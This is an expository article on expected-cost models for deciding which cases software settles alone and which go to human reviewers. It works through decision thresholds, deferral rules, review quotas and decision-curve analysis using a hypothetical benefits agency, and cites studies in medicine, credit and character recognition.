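# Expected-cost models for allocating decisions between machines and human reviewers

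## The decision problem and its costs

An expected-cost model for allocating decisions is used to determine which cases a predictive system should decide alone, which a person should decide, and which they should decide together. The modeller assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, to human review and to delay, multiplies each cost by the probability of incurring it, and chooses the allocation with the lowest total. Hospitals face this problem when software reads X-rays, banks when it scores card payments, and benefits agencies when it flags claims that look invalid. The calculation is old and mostly easy, but the costs and probabilities it requires are much harder to obtain.

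### Who settles the case

Decision authority is the power to settle a case, and an institution can allocate it in four ways. The machine can decide alone, and its output takes effect without human review. A person can decide without seeing any machine output. The machine can settle some cases and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral, or sometimes rejection, referral or escalation. Or a person can decide every case after seeing the machine's output.

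In both deferral and advice, the software comes first and a human second, but the institution pays for a person's attention on only a fraction of the cases under deferral and on all of them under advice. Under advice, the person's judgement is also no longer independent of the machine's.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes researchers in psychiatry and clinical psychology who wanted statistical rules to replace the clinician, whereas the usual practice in medicine and weather forecasting was to give the rule's output to an expert, who made the final decision. The paper also reports an experiment in which six general radiologists judged whether breast abnormalities were malignant. Accuracy was measured as the chance of picking out the malignant case from a pair containing one malignant and one benign. The radiologists scored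 0.81 unaided and 0.87 when they had the rule's estimate. The rule alone, working from the radiologists' own ratings of each image, scored 0.85. Accuracy figures are not enough to decide whether the gain of 0.02 over the rule justifies paying a radiologist for a final opinion on every image.

### Two errors and their prices

The models start from yes-or-no decisions about whether to take some action, such as ordering a biopsy or stopping a payment. Each case either warrants the action or does not. A false positive is acting on a case that does not warrant it, and a false negative is failing to act on a case that does. Despite its name, a positive is often bad news for the decision subject, the person whose case it is. The error cost is the loss that the institution assigns to one error of either kind, and it usually differs between the two kinds.

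In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a benefits agency must pay or stop each claim. Stopping a valid claim costs 1,500 euros, and paying an invalid one costs 500. People disagree about whose losses the 1,500 euros should include, but the figure is taken as given for now.

| | The claim is valid | The claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The agency stops it | 1,500 euros (false positive) | 0 |
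| The agency pays it | 0 | 500 euros (false negative) |

The agency can also send a claim to a caseworker, at a review cost of 30 euros per claim. The caseworker errs on 4% of valid claims and 4% of invalid ones.

A table like this is a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each combination of decision and true state. Costs can be measured in money, but Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also allows wasted time or the severity of an illness. Elkan requires a wrong decision to cost more than the right one for the same case. If stopping a claim cost less than paying it, whether or not the claim was valid, the agency would stop every claim and need no prediction. Elkan also shows that multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes no decision. So if the agency can only pay or stop a claim, the only cost information it needs is that one error costs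 three times as much as the other. The absolute amounts matter once it can also send the claim for review at 30 euros.

Such a table is easy to get wrong. Elkan gives an example that comes with a public set of German credit data. The table assigns a bank costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. If the bank has one applicant for each of these four outcomes, it earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends 4 down. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it ends 4 up. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The problem is the cost of 1, which is a missed profit, whereas the 5 is money actually lost. Elkan calls for measuring every entry against a single fixed baseline, such as the bank's position before it decides.

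That criticism matters less for choosing an action than for keeping accounts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff possible in the same true state leaves the decision rule unchanged. Applying this to the bank's real cash flows produces exactly the table that Elkan criticises. That table gives the right action for every applicant, but it can't be used to compare two years in which the mix of good and bad applicants differed. The benefits table is of the same type, so it can be used to rank ways of handling one set of claims, but it should not be used to judge whether the agency did better this year than last.

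Treating costs as fixed is also a simplification. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the cost varies from case to case. A real agency would likewise lose more on a large invalid claim than on a small one.

### When to act without review

Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid, and leave the caseworker out for the moment. If the agency stops the claim, it makes an error only when the claim is valid, which has probability 1 − p. If it pays, it makes an error only when the claim is invalid. Writing c_FP and c_FN for the costs of a false positive and a false negative, the expected costs are:

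- stop: (1 − p) × c_FP
- pay: p × c_FN

Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the rule is to act when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

For the agency, the right-hand side is 1,500 / (1,500 + 500), or 0.75. Without review, the agency should stop a claim only when the probability that it is invalid exceeds 75%.

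| p | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,350 euros | 50 euros |
| 0.60 | 600 euros | 300 euros |
| 0.75 | 375 euros | 375 euros |
| 0.90 | 150 euros | 450 euros |

In the row for 0.60, the claim is more likely invalid than valid, but the agency should still pay it. Standard learning methods aim for the highest share of correct answers, which, as Elkan notes, amounts to a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if both errors cost the same. Here it would waste an expected 300 euros on every claim scored at 0.60. The expected cost of the better action peaks at 375 euros when the score is 0.75, so claims near that threshold are the natural candidates for a caseworker's time.

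Different error costs give different thresholds. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a student who may drop out, where needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should step in at any probability above 0.091. Some medical thresholds are similarly low. According to the National Academies Press' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would start anticoagulant treatment at a 5 to 10% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. The formula can also be used to infer relative costs from a threshold. A threshold of 5% means treating a missed embolism as 19 times as bad as needless treatment, and a threshold of 10% means treating it as 9 times as bad. An agency that stops claims at 0.5 implicitly treats its two errors as equally bad.

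Some language models break this simple rule. Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets. They asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then posed the same case again with costs attached. Before fine-tuning, the models often chose an action that contradicted the probability they had just reported, and the probability itself shifted once costs appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more coherent. An institution could also avoid most of these inconsistencies by asking the model only for the probability, without mentioning costs, and applying the threshold in ordinary code.

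### What the probability has to mean

All of this assumes that p is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turn out positive. A machine can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, which treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, though it tends to rank cases correctly. Suppose that 60% of claims scored 0.95 are in fact invalid. The agency would stop them all, at an expected cost of 600 euros each, when paying them would have an expected cost of 300. Elkan's remedy is to find by experiment the score that corresponds to the true threshold and use it as the cutoff. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) likewise treats a well-calibrated probability with an adjusted threshold as generally equivalent to building the costs into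 the training.

The base rate, the share of all cases that truly call for action, appears nowhere in the rule. It has not gone away; a calibrated p already contains it. It becomes visible when one asks how strong the evidence must be. Swets and colleagues give the optimal threshold on that scale, where strength means how many times likelier the evidence is in a positive case than in a negative one. With correct decisions set at zero, their formula reduces to

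(share of negatives / share of positives) × (c_FP / c_FN).

If one claim in ten were invalid, the agency would need evidence 9 × 3 = 27 times as likely to come from an invalid claim as from a valid one. If half were invalid, the evidence would need to be only 3 times as likely. In both cases, the resulting probability that the claim is invalid is 0.75.

The base rate also affects how many extra false alarms a more lenient threshold produces for each additional case it finds. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for mammography in which a strict threshold finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer, while a lenient one finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. At those rates, among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% have cancer, the lenient threshold finds 48 more cancers and produces 204 more false alarms, or about four for each extra cancer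 found. In a population where 1% have cancer, it produces about 200 more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

A machine trained at one base rate and used at another will therefore give wrong probabilities. The correction is simple if only the base rate has changed, so that valid and invalid claims each look the same as they did in training. Elkan proves the general result, which is easiest to apply in odds, p / (1 − p). The corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds. Suppose the agency's system was trained on files in which 20% of claims were invalid, and is now used on claims of which 5% are. A claim that it scores at 0.75 then has a probability of about 0.39 of being invalid. The expected cost is 919 euros for stopping the claim and 194 euros for paying it.

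The correction does not work for some cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, from novelty, where the case resembles nothing in the training data. A calibrated probability near the threshold fairly describes the overlapping evidence in an ambiguous case, but the score for a novel case may be close to 0 or 1 and still wrong. If the agency launches a new benefit, a score of 0.02 on one of the first claims is not a good reason to pay it without review.

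### Where the approach comes from

The idea of assigning costs to errors belongs to statistical decision theory. Tucker (1974), in *A Study of Character Recognition Using Geometric Moments*, traces it from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing, which has two kinds of risk, to Abraham Wald. In 1947 Wald generalised the theory to experiments that proceed in stages. His framework treated the loss from a bad final decision and the cost of gathering observations separately. Human review fits this framework as an additional observation that the agency can pay for before it makes a final decision.

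Signal detection theory grew out of the engineering problem of telling an electronic signal from noise. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the optimal threshold for this problem in 1954, and psychologists later applied the theory widely. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) applied the same expected-value reasoning to the choice between a person and an automatic system.

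Deferral has its own precursor in character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of noisy characters as a statistical decision and sought the system with the lowest expected risk or, alternatively, the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule as finding the most probable reading and rejecting the character if that reading's probability falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. If a misreading costs 100 and a rejection costs 5, the machine should reject whenever it is less than 95% sure.

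Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how much work such a rule can create. Each rejected character has more than a 5% chance of being misread, so a machine that would misread 2% of characters with no rejections can reject at most 40% of them. An institution can use this limit to plan its staffing, provided that the probabilities are calibrated.

The simplest version of Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for each rejection and doesn't add the cost of reviewer errors. Deferring a benefits claim to a caseworker costs 30 euros, and the caseworker gets 4% of claims wrong. Each error costs 1,500 or 500 euros, depending on the kind of claim, so the expected cost of deferral varies with p.

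## Choosing a human or a machine for a whole task

Before comparing costs claim by claim, an agency can compare them for the whole task and let either the machine or its caseworkers decide every claim. This comparison requires only average error rates, a base rate and costs, not a score for each claim. An institution also faces this choice when it considers whether to buy a system.

Engineers call this problem function allocation, and they long relied on lists and rules of thumb to solve it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional strategies. Comparison allocation gives each function to whichever of the two is more capable, often using a list edited by Fitts in 1951 that describes people as better at judgement and machines as better at repetitive work. Leftover allocation automates every function it can and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation keeps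 a human operator wherever automation would cost more than hiring one. The first strategy leaves out the costs of errors and labour, and the third, at least in this simple form, leaves out how often each party errs.

Quantitative methods are still in the minority. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classed 39% of 123 sources published since 1983 as qualitative, 24% as quantitative and 27% as mixed. The quantitative work was not significantly newer than the rest. A shortage of data may be one reason there is not more of it. Inagaki cites Thomas Sheridan's objection that Fitts's list is useful only with data from the particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist.

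### The expected-value criterion

Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed their criterion for failure detection, in which a person or an automatic system must notice that something has gone wrong. The criterion requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for both the person and the system, the prior probability of a failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones. In the benefits example, the failure is an invalid claim.

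The inequality follows from the costs already introduced. Let π be the base rate of invalid claims. Let m be the miss rate, the share of invalid claims that a decision-maker pays, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of valid claims that it stops. A claim leads to a false negative with probability π × m and to a false positive with probability (1 − π) × f, so the expected error cost per claim is

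π × m × c_FN + (1 − π) × f × c_FP.

Each decision-maker also has a running cost per claim, k. For the caseworker this is the review cost, and for the machine it is the price of the system and its upkeep divided by the number of claims. Write H for the human and M for the machine. Adding k to each side and rearranging, the human is the cheaper choice when

π × (m_M − m_H) × c_FN > (1 − π) × (f_H − f_M) × c_FP + (k_H − k_M).

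The left side is the value of the extra invalid claims that the human catches. The right side is the cost of the human's extra false alarms plus the extra running cost. The comparison needs no separate terms for the benefits of correct decisions, because error costs are measured relative to the correct decision, which has a cost of zero.

The formula has to include both error rates. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker that rejected everything would catch every error, and it would look perfect if false alarms cost nothing. An agency that stopped all claims would miss no invalid ones, but its expected cost would be 1,425 euros per claim when 5% of claims are invalid.

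If one decision-maker has lower miss and false-alarm rates and costs no more to run, it is the better choice at any base rate and any error costs. If the two have the same false-alarm rate and running cost, the one that misses less is better. As positive cases become very rare, the left side shrinks towards zero, so the choice depends almost entirely on false alarms and running costs.

### Full review in the benefits example

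Suppose 5% of claims are invalid. The machine misses 30% of the invalid claims and stops 1% of the valid ones, and we assume for now that it costs nothing to run. The caseworker still errs on 4% of each kind and costs 30 euros per claim.

| Arrangement | Cost of stopping valid claims | Cost of paying invalid claims | Review cost | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers settle every claim | 57.00 | 1.00 | 30.00 | 88.00 euros |
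| The machine settles every claim | 14.25 | 7.50 | 0 | 21.75 euros |
| The agency pays every claim | 0 | 25.00 | 0 | 25.00 euros |

Full human review costs four times as much as using the machine, although the caseworker is far better at finding invalid claims. In the inequality, the caseworker's extra detections are worth 6.50 euros per claim, but the extra false alarms cost 42.75 euros and the review costs another 30.

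The caseworker's 4% error rate leads to many wrongly stopped claims because most claims are valid. Of every 1,000 claims, 950 are valid, and the caseworker wrongly stops 38 of them. The caseworker also catches 48 of the 50 invalid claims, so 44% of the stopped claims are valid. The 38 errors cost 57,000 euros, and the 48 detections save 24,000, so the agency would be better off paying every claim than using caseworkers, even if they were unpaid. The machine wrongly stops about 10 valid claims per 1,000 and catches 35 invalid ones.

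Better training would not make full review worthwhile at these prices. Even a caseworker who never made a mistake would cost 30 euros per claim, which is more than the 25 euros per claim the agency loses by paying everyone. Having a perfect caseworker review every claim would be worthwhile only if more than 6% of claims were invalid and the caseworker had a lower expected cost than the machine.

Before running costs, the machine saves only 3.25 euros per claim compared with paying everyone, so its running cost matters. If the system costs 100,000 euros a year and the agency handles 10,000 claims a year, it adds 10 euros per claim, and the agency should pay everyone instead. With 100,000 claims, it adds 1 euro per claim, and the machine is still the cheapest choice.

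The result also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are invalid. With the other figures unchanged, paying everyone is cheapest when this rate is below about 4%, and full human review becomes cheapest only above about 43%. An agency should measure the rate instead of asking its experts to guess it. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) summarises research showing that people estimate proportions fairly well, except when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Failures that call for a monitoring system are usually rare, so the base rate tends to lie in the range where people's estimates are worst. An agency that mistook a true rate of 2% for 5% would install the machine and lose 17.70 euros per claim, when paying everyone would have cost 10.

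Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A standard alternative in decision theory is minimax, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If the agency knew nothing about the base rate, its caseworkers would cost at most 90 euros per claim, if every claim was valid, and the machine at most 150, if every claim was invalid. Minimax therefore favours the caseworkers, whereas expected value favours the machine. But this means planning for every claimant to be ineligible, which is hard to justify once the agency has any data.

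### When people disagree about the error costs

Error rates can be measured, but the figures of 500 and 1,500 euros are partly value judgements, and officials, claimants and taxpayers may never agree on them. The agency can still calculate how much the figures would have to change to alter the choice between a human and a machine.

If paying an invalid claim costs x euros, full human review costs 87 + 0.002x euros per claim and the machine costs 14.25 + 0.015x. The two are equal when x is 72.75 / 0.013, or about 5,600 euros, which is 11 times the agency's figure. Caseworkers should settle every claim only if x is higher than that. The machine costs the same as paying everyone when x is about 407 euros, much closer to the agency's figure. So people whose estimates of x range from 300 to 2,000 euros would disagree about whether to use the machine, but they should all reject full human review.

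Changing the other error cost doesn't make the caseworkers the cheaper choice either. Even if wrongly stopping a valid claim cost nothing, the caseworkers would still cost 31 euros per claim, compared with 7.50 for the machine.

The break-even point is often clearer as a ratio. At 5,600 euros, paying an invalid claim is about 3.7 times as bad as stopping a valid one, whereas by the agency's own figures it is one third as bad. Reports should state the review cost alongside the ratio, because the ratio would fall to 2.2 if review were free.

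Decision curve analysis extends this check to a range of values. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed it to compare medical prediction models without collecting a full set of costs. As in the embolism example, they infer the relative weight of the two errors from the threshold probability t at which a patient would choose treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%.

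For each threshold, the analyst calculates the net benefit. In the notation used here, it is

π × (1 − m) − (1 − π) × f × t / (1 − t).

The first term is the share of all cases that the method correctly flags. The second is the share that it wrongly flags, multiplied by the odds at the threshold to put it in the same unit. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 true cases in every 100 people with no false alarms. The odds t / (1 − t) equal c_FP / c_FN, so net benefit is the saving compared with never acting, divided by the cost of a false negative. It therefore ranks methods in the same order as expected error cost.

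The calculation can also include the cost of review, using a deduction that Vickers and colleagues describe as test harm. The analyst decides how many people it would be worth testing with a perfect test to find one true case, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number. If an invalid claim costs 500 euros and a review costs 30, the agency would accept about 17 reviews per invalid claim found, so the deduction is 0.06.

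The table applies this to the benefits example. It fixes the cost of stopping a valid claim at 1,500 euros, varies the cost of paying an invalid one, and includes the review cost. Each entry is the net benefit per 1,000 claims, which is always zero for paying everyone.

| Threshold | Implied cost of paying an invalid claim | Machine | Caseworkers | Stopping everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,500 euros | 33.9 | 41.6 | −55.6 |
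| 25% | 4,500 euros | 31.8 | 28.7 | −266.7 |
| 50% | 1,500 euros | 25.5 | −10.0 | −900.0 |
| 75% | 500 euros | 6.5 | −126.0 | −2,800.0 |
| 80% | 375 euros | −3.0 | −184.0 | −3,750.0 |

A decision curve is a graph of these columns against the threshold. The caseworkers' line is highest at the 10% threshold and falls below the machine's at about 21%, which corresponds to the break-even cost of 5,600 euros. The table slightly favors the caseworkers because it keeps the machine's error rates fixed. If missed invalid claims became more expensive, the agency could lower the score at which the machine stops a claim. With well-calibrated scores, the break-even cost would then be higher than 5,600 euros.

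An important part of the method is comparing the model with acting on everyone or no one. Vickers and colleagues cite a study in which a prostate cancer model did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk. In their own hypothetical example, a model is better than biopsying everyone at any threshold above 2 or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using it is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

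Analysts should choose the range of reasonable thresholds before they look at the curve. Vickers and colleagues warn against the common mistake of recommending a threshold because the model performs best there. If one option has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the institution can adopt it without agreeing on a single threshold. If the best option changes within the range, Vickers and colleagues would call the model unproven, or useful only to people with particular preferences. By that standard, the machine in the benefits example is unproven for anyone who considers 375 euros a reasonable cost to assign to paying an invalid claim.

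The range of thresholds itself needs a justification. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds from 5% to 20% for extra monitoring or drugs to prevent bleeding after surgery. It starts at 5% because that exceeds the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5%. But the usual rate doesn't show how harmful the precaution is. If closer monitoring is cheap and safe, it might be worthwhile at a 2% risk, which is below the range tested.

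### What the averages hide

Even when the costs are undisputed, comparing a human and a machine on a whole task can only show which has the lower average cost. Inagaki objects that a fixed allocation assumes one party is always better, although people tire and conditions change. For example, airline pilots usually steer during takeoff and often let automation steer while cruising. Assigning steering permanently to either one would make the aircraft worse.

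Inagaki's mathematical model concerns an engine-failure alert during takeoff. The pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue, and the alert may be false. The standard response is to stop below a critical speed and continue above it. Inagaki calculated the expected loss given an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

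The benefits agency could face a similar situation. Suppose that 1,000 of its 10,000 claims involve income from abroad, and that 300 of these are invalid. The machine misses 140 of the invalid claims and stops 50 of the 700 valid ones, at a cost of 145 euros per claim. If caseworkers keep their 4% error rate on these claims, the cost is 78 euros per claim, including the review. On the other 9,000 claims, the machine makes few mistakes and costs about 8 euros per claim.

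These figures are consistent with the machine's overall average of 21.75 euros. If the agency sends only the claims with foreign income to caseworkers, the average falls to 15.05 euros. Caseworkers cost four times as much as the machine across the whole task, but they cost less than the machine on these claims, which make up a tenth of the total. The agency can look for such groups by measuring both error rates separately for each type of claim, or it can use the machine's score to decide which individual claims are worth reviewing.

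## When reviewing a single case is worth its cost

An agency that has a score for each claim can pay the claim, stop it, or send it to a caseworker. The expected cost of each action depends on p, the probability that the claim is invalid, and the agency should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. We assume for now that the caseworker judges the claim without seeing the machine's answer and that delay adds no cost.

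### A reviewer who makes no mistakes

Suppose first that the caseworker is always right. Review then costs 30 euros, whatever the claim turns out to be. Paying without review has an expected cost of 500p, so review is cheaper than paying when p is above 30 / 500, or 0.06. Stopping without review has an expected cost of 1,500 × (1 − p), so review is cheaper than stopping when 1 − p is above 30 / 1,500, or when p is below 0.98.

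The agency should therefore pay claims below 0.06, review those from 0.06 to 0.98 and stop those above 0.98. Writing k for the review cost, the review zone is

k / c_FN < p < 1 − k / c_FP.

The earlier threshold of 0.75 no longer decides any claim, because it falls well inside the range sent to human review. The machine now needs 94% confidence to pay a claim and 98% confidence to stop one. The second requirement is stricter because wrongly stopping a claim costs three times as much as wrongly paying one.

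*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a rule of this form for medicine, with a diagnostic test in place of the benefits agency's caseworker. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treats without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and orders the test if it is in between. The thresholds also depend on the test's reliability and its risk to the patient.

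### A reviewer who makes mistakes

With the caseworker's 4% error rate, review costs 30 euros plus the expected cost of the errors:

30 + 0.04 × 500p + 0.04 × 1,500 × (1 − p) = 90 − 40p.

Paying costs the same as review when 500p = 90 − 40p, which gives p = 0.167. Stopping costs the same as review when 1,500 × (1 − p) = 90 − 40p, which gives p = 0.966. Review is cheapest between these two values, a range that has narrowed at both ends.

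| p | Pay | Stop | Review without mistakes | Review with 4% mistakes | Best action with the 4% caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15 | 1,455 | 30 | 88.80 | pay |
| 0.10 | 50 | 1,350 | 30 | 86.00 | pay |
| 0.30 | 150 | 1,050 | 30 | 78.00 | review |
| 0.75 | 375 | 375 | 30 | 60.00 | review |
| 0.90 | 450 | 150 | 30 | 54.00 | review |
| 0.97 | 485 | 45 | 30 | 51.20 | stop |

With m_H for the caseworker's miss rate and f_H for the false-alarm rate, the two boundaries are

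- lower: (k + f_H × c_FP) / ((1 − m_H) × c_FN + f_H × c_FP)
- upper: ((1 − f_H) × c_FP − k) / ((1 − f_H) × c_FP + m_H × c_FN).

The lower boundary moves much further than the upper one because the caseworker's mistakes cost more on claims with low scores. Almost all of those claims are valid, and on a valid claim the caseworker's 4% error rate costs an expected 60 euros per claim, twice the price of the review. Most claims with high scores are invalid, and the caseworker's typical mistake is to pay one, which costs only 500 euros per mistake.

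Low-scoring claims should go unreviewed because the review would not change the decision. In medicine, according to the National Academies Press, a test is useful only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. If a caseworker calls a claim scored at 0.05 invalid, and the caseworker's errors are unrelated to the score, the probability that the claim is invalid rises to about 56%. That is still below the 75% threshold, so the agency should pay the claim, as it would have done without the 30-euro review.

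### When no case should be reviewed

Lonkar states the condition for review in a form that applies beyond yes-or-no decisions. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads amounts, dates and account numbers from documents. Let q be the probability that the machine has read a field correctly, L the loss from an error, c the review cost, and r_H the reviewer's residual error, the chance that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the machine's answer costs (1 − q) × L on average, and review costs c + r_H × L. Review is therefore cheaper only if

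q < 1 − r_H − c / L.

For example, if a misread invoice total costs 200 euros, a check costs 2 euros and reviewers leave 1% of totals wrong, the company should check every total that the machine has less than a 98% chance of getting right. If this threshold is zero or negative, as it is when a check and an error each cost 2 euros, no field is worth checking, however unreliable the machine is.

The limit is lower for a yes-or-no decision with equal error costs. A calibrated machine that picks the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so review cannot lower the expected cost once r_H + c / L reaches 0.5.

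Lonkar's condition uses the same loss, L, for every error, but the benefits example has two different losses. If the agency set L to 500 euros when the machine proposes to pay and 1,500 euros when it proposes to stop payment, the review zone would run from 0.10 to 0.94. The correct zone is 0.167 to 0.966, because a caseworker who overturns a correct payment causes a loss of 1,500 euros, not 500.

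With unequal costs, the review zone disappears when review is too expensive even for a claim at 0.75, where settling it automatically costs the most, 375 euros. Review there costs k + (m_H + f_H) × 375. No claim is worth reviewing if

k ≥ 375 × (1 − m_H − f_H),

which is 345 euros for this caseworker. Or, keeping the price at 30 euros, a caseworker would have to err on 46% of both kinds of claim before review became worthless everywhere. Few agencies will be near either limit. It is more common for the zone to exist but contain hardly any cases. If a weak machine gave every claim a score of 0.05, the agency should pay them all and review none.

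### Allocating a fixed number of reviews

Caseworkers may not have time for every claim in the review zone. To see which claims they should review first, suppose that 10,000 claims fall into four groups by score. Together, the groups match the error rates used for the whole-task comparison. At a threshold of 0.75, the machine misses 150 of the 500 invalid claims and stops 95 of the 9,500 valid ones.

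| Share of the group that is invalid | Claims | Automatic action | Cost per claim, automatic | Cost per claim, reviewed | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 9,255 | pay | 3.24 | 89.74 | −86.50 |
| 30% | 300 | pay | 150.00 | 78.00 | 72.00 |
| 76% | 395 | stop | 356.96 | 59.52 | 297.44 |
| 98% | 50 | stop | 30.00 | 50.80 | −20.80 |

If caseworkers review the two middle groups, 695 claims in all, the average cost falls to 7.84 euros per claim. The average is 21.75 euros with the machine alone, 88 with full review, and 15.05 if caseworkers review the 1,000 claims with foreign income.

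Now suppose there is time for only 300 reviews. The agency should rank claims by expected saving, which is the cost of the best automatic action minus the cost of review, and take the reviews from the 76% group. That saves about 89,000 euros. Many systems instead send people the least certain cases, meaning those with probabilities closest to 0.5. That rule would select the 30% group, since 0.30 is closer to 0.5 than 0.76 is, and save 21,600 euros. Predictions for that group are slightly less certain, but mistakes there cost 500 euros each instead of 1,500.

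Measuring each claim's distance from 0.75 instead of 0.5 still doesn't show which claims are worth reviewing. Claims at 0.5 and 1.0 are equally far from 0.75, but review saves 180 euros on the first and wastes 50 on the second. Ranking claims by distance also gives a different order from ranking them by savings when errors cost more on some claims than on others. Suppose a claim has a score of 0.10, meaning a 90% chance that it is valid, but paying it wrongly would cost 5,000 euros. A review would save 396 euros, more than on any claim in the table.

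The rankings do agree under one common set of assumptions. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume perfect reviewers and count every error equally. The value of reviewing a case is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.5, so the most uncertain cases are also the most valuable to review.

Returns to review diminish because a sensible agency first reviews the cases where review saves the most. In the example, the first 395 reviews save 297 euros each and the next 300 save 72 euros each. After that, each review loses money. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that returns diminish in general, provided that reviewing one case does not change the saving from another. A long queue violates this condition because each added case delays the others.

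Muric and Minton found the same pattern in simulations and then in their own software for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. F1 exceeded 0.985 when people reviewed fewer than 3% of the pairs, and approached 0.99 when they reviewed fewer than 5%. But Muric and Minton had no true labels for these pairs, so they calculated the figures by assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no errors. The exact F1 values are therefore less believable than the finding that F1 levels off as people review more pairs.

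A fixed quota can require an agency to review cases that cost more to review than the review saves. If the law required caseworkers to examine a tenth of all claims, the agency would have to review 305 claims beyond the 695 worth reviewing, at a loss of about 23,100 euros. Finding out how often the machine errs might still justify that loss, but the agency should count it as a cost of measurement.

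The calculation also shows how much extra staff are worth. With 300 reviews available, one more would prevent errors costing 327 euros, so the agency could pay up to that much for it. After the 395th review, that amount drops to 102 euros. If some reviews take much longer than others, the agency should set its limit in hours, as Lonkar allows, and rank claims by saving per hour.

An average over all reviewed cases doesn't show this drop. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates a break-even review cost by dividing the total error cost that a policy saves by the share of cases it sends to people. In its tests on 15 datasets, with a false positive costing 1, the break-even rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a false negative rose from 5 to 50. This figure is useful for accepting or rejecting a whole policy, but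 not for deciding how far review should extend. For the 695 claims, the break-even is 230 euros, so the policy would look worthwhile at a review cost of 150 euros, even though the agency would lose 48 euros on each claim in the 30% group.

### The 2019 retinopathy study

So far we have assumed that the caseworker is equally good at every claim. But some cases are hard for people too, and sending those to a person achieves little. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried to predict both the machine's error and the human's error on each case. They used a neural network to decide, from photographs of the back of the eye, whether each patient needed a specialist. Doctors use these photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from high blood sugar.

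Several doctors had graded each test image independently, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade. The researchers treated the agreed grade as the truth, estimated how often doctors erred on each image, and compared that with the network's chance of error. The network was better on average, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images.

A hospital would not know these error rates for a new patient, so the researchers trained two small networks to predict them. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, as a stand-in for human error. The other predicted whether the main network would disagree with the doctors. The researchers ranked the images by predicted human error minus predicted machine error, assigned the highest-ranked images to the machine, and divided the available doctors' grades equally among the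 rest.

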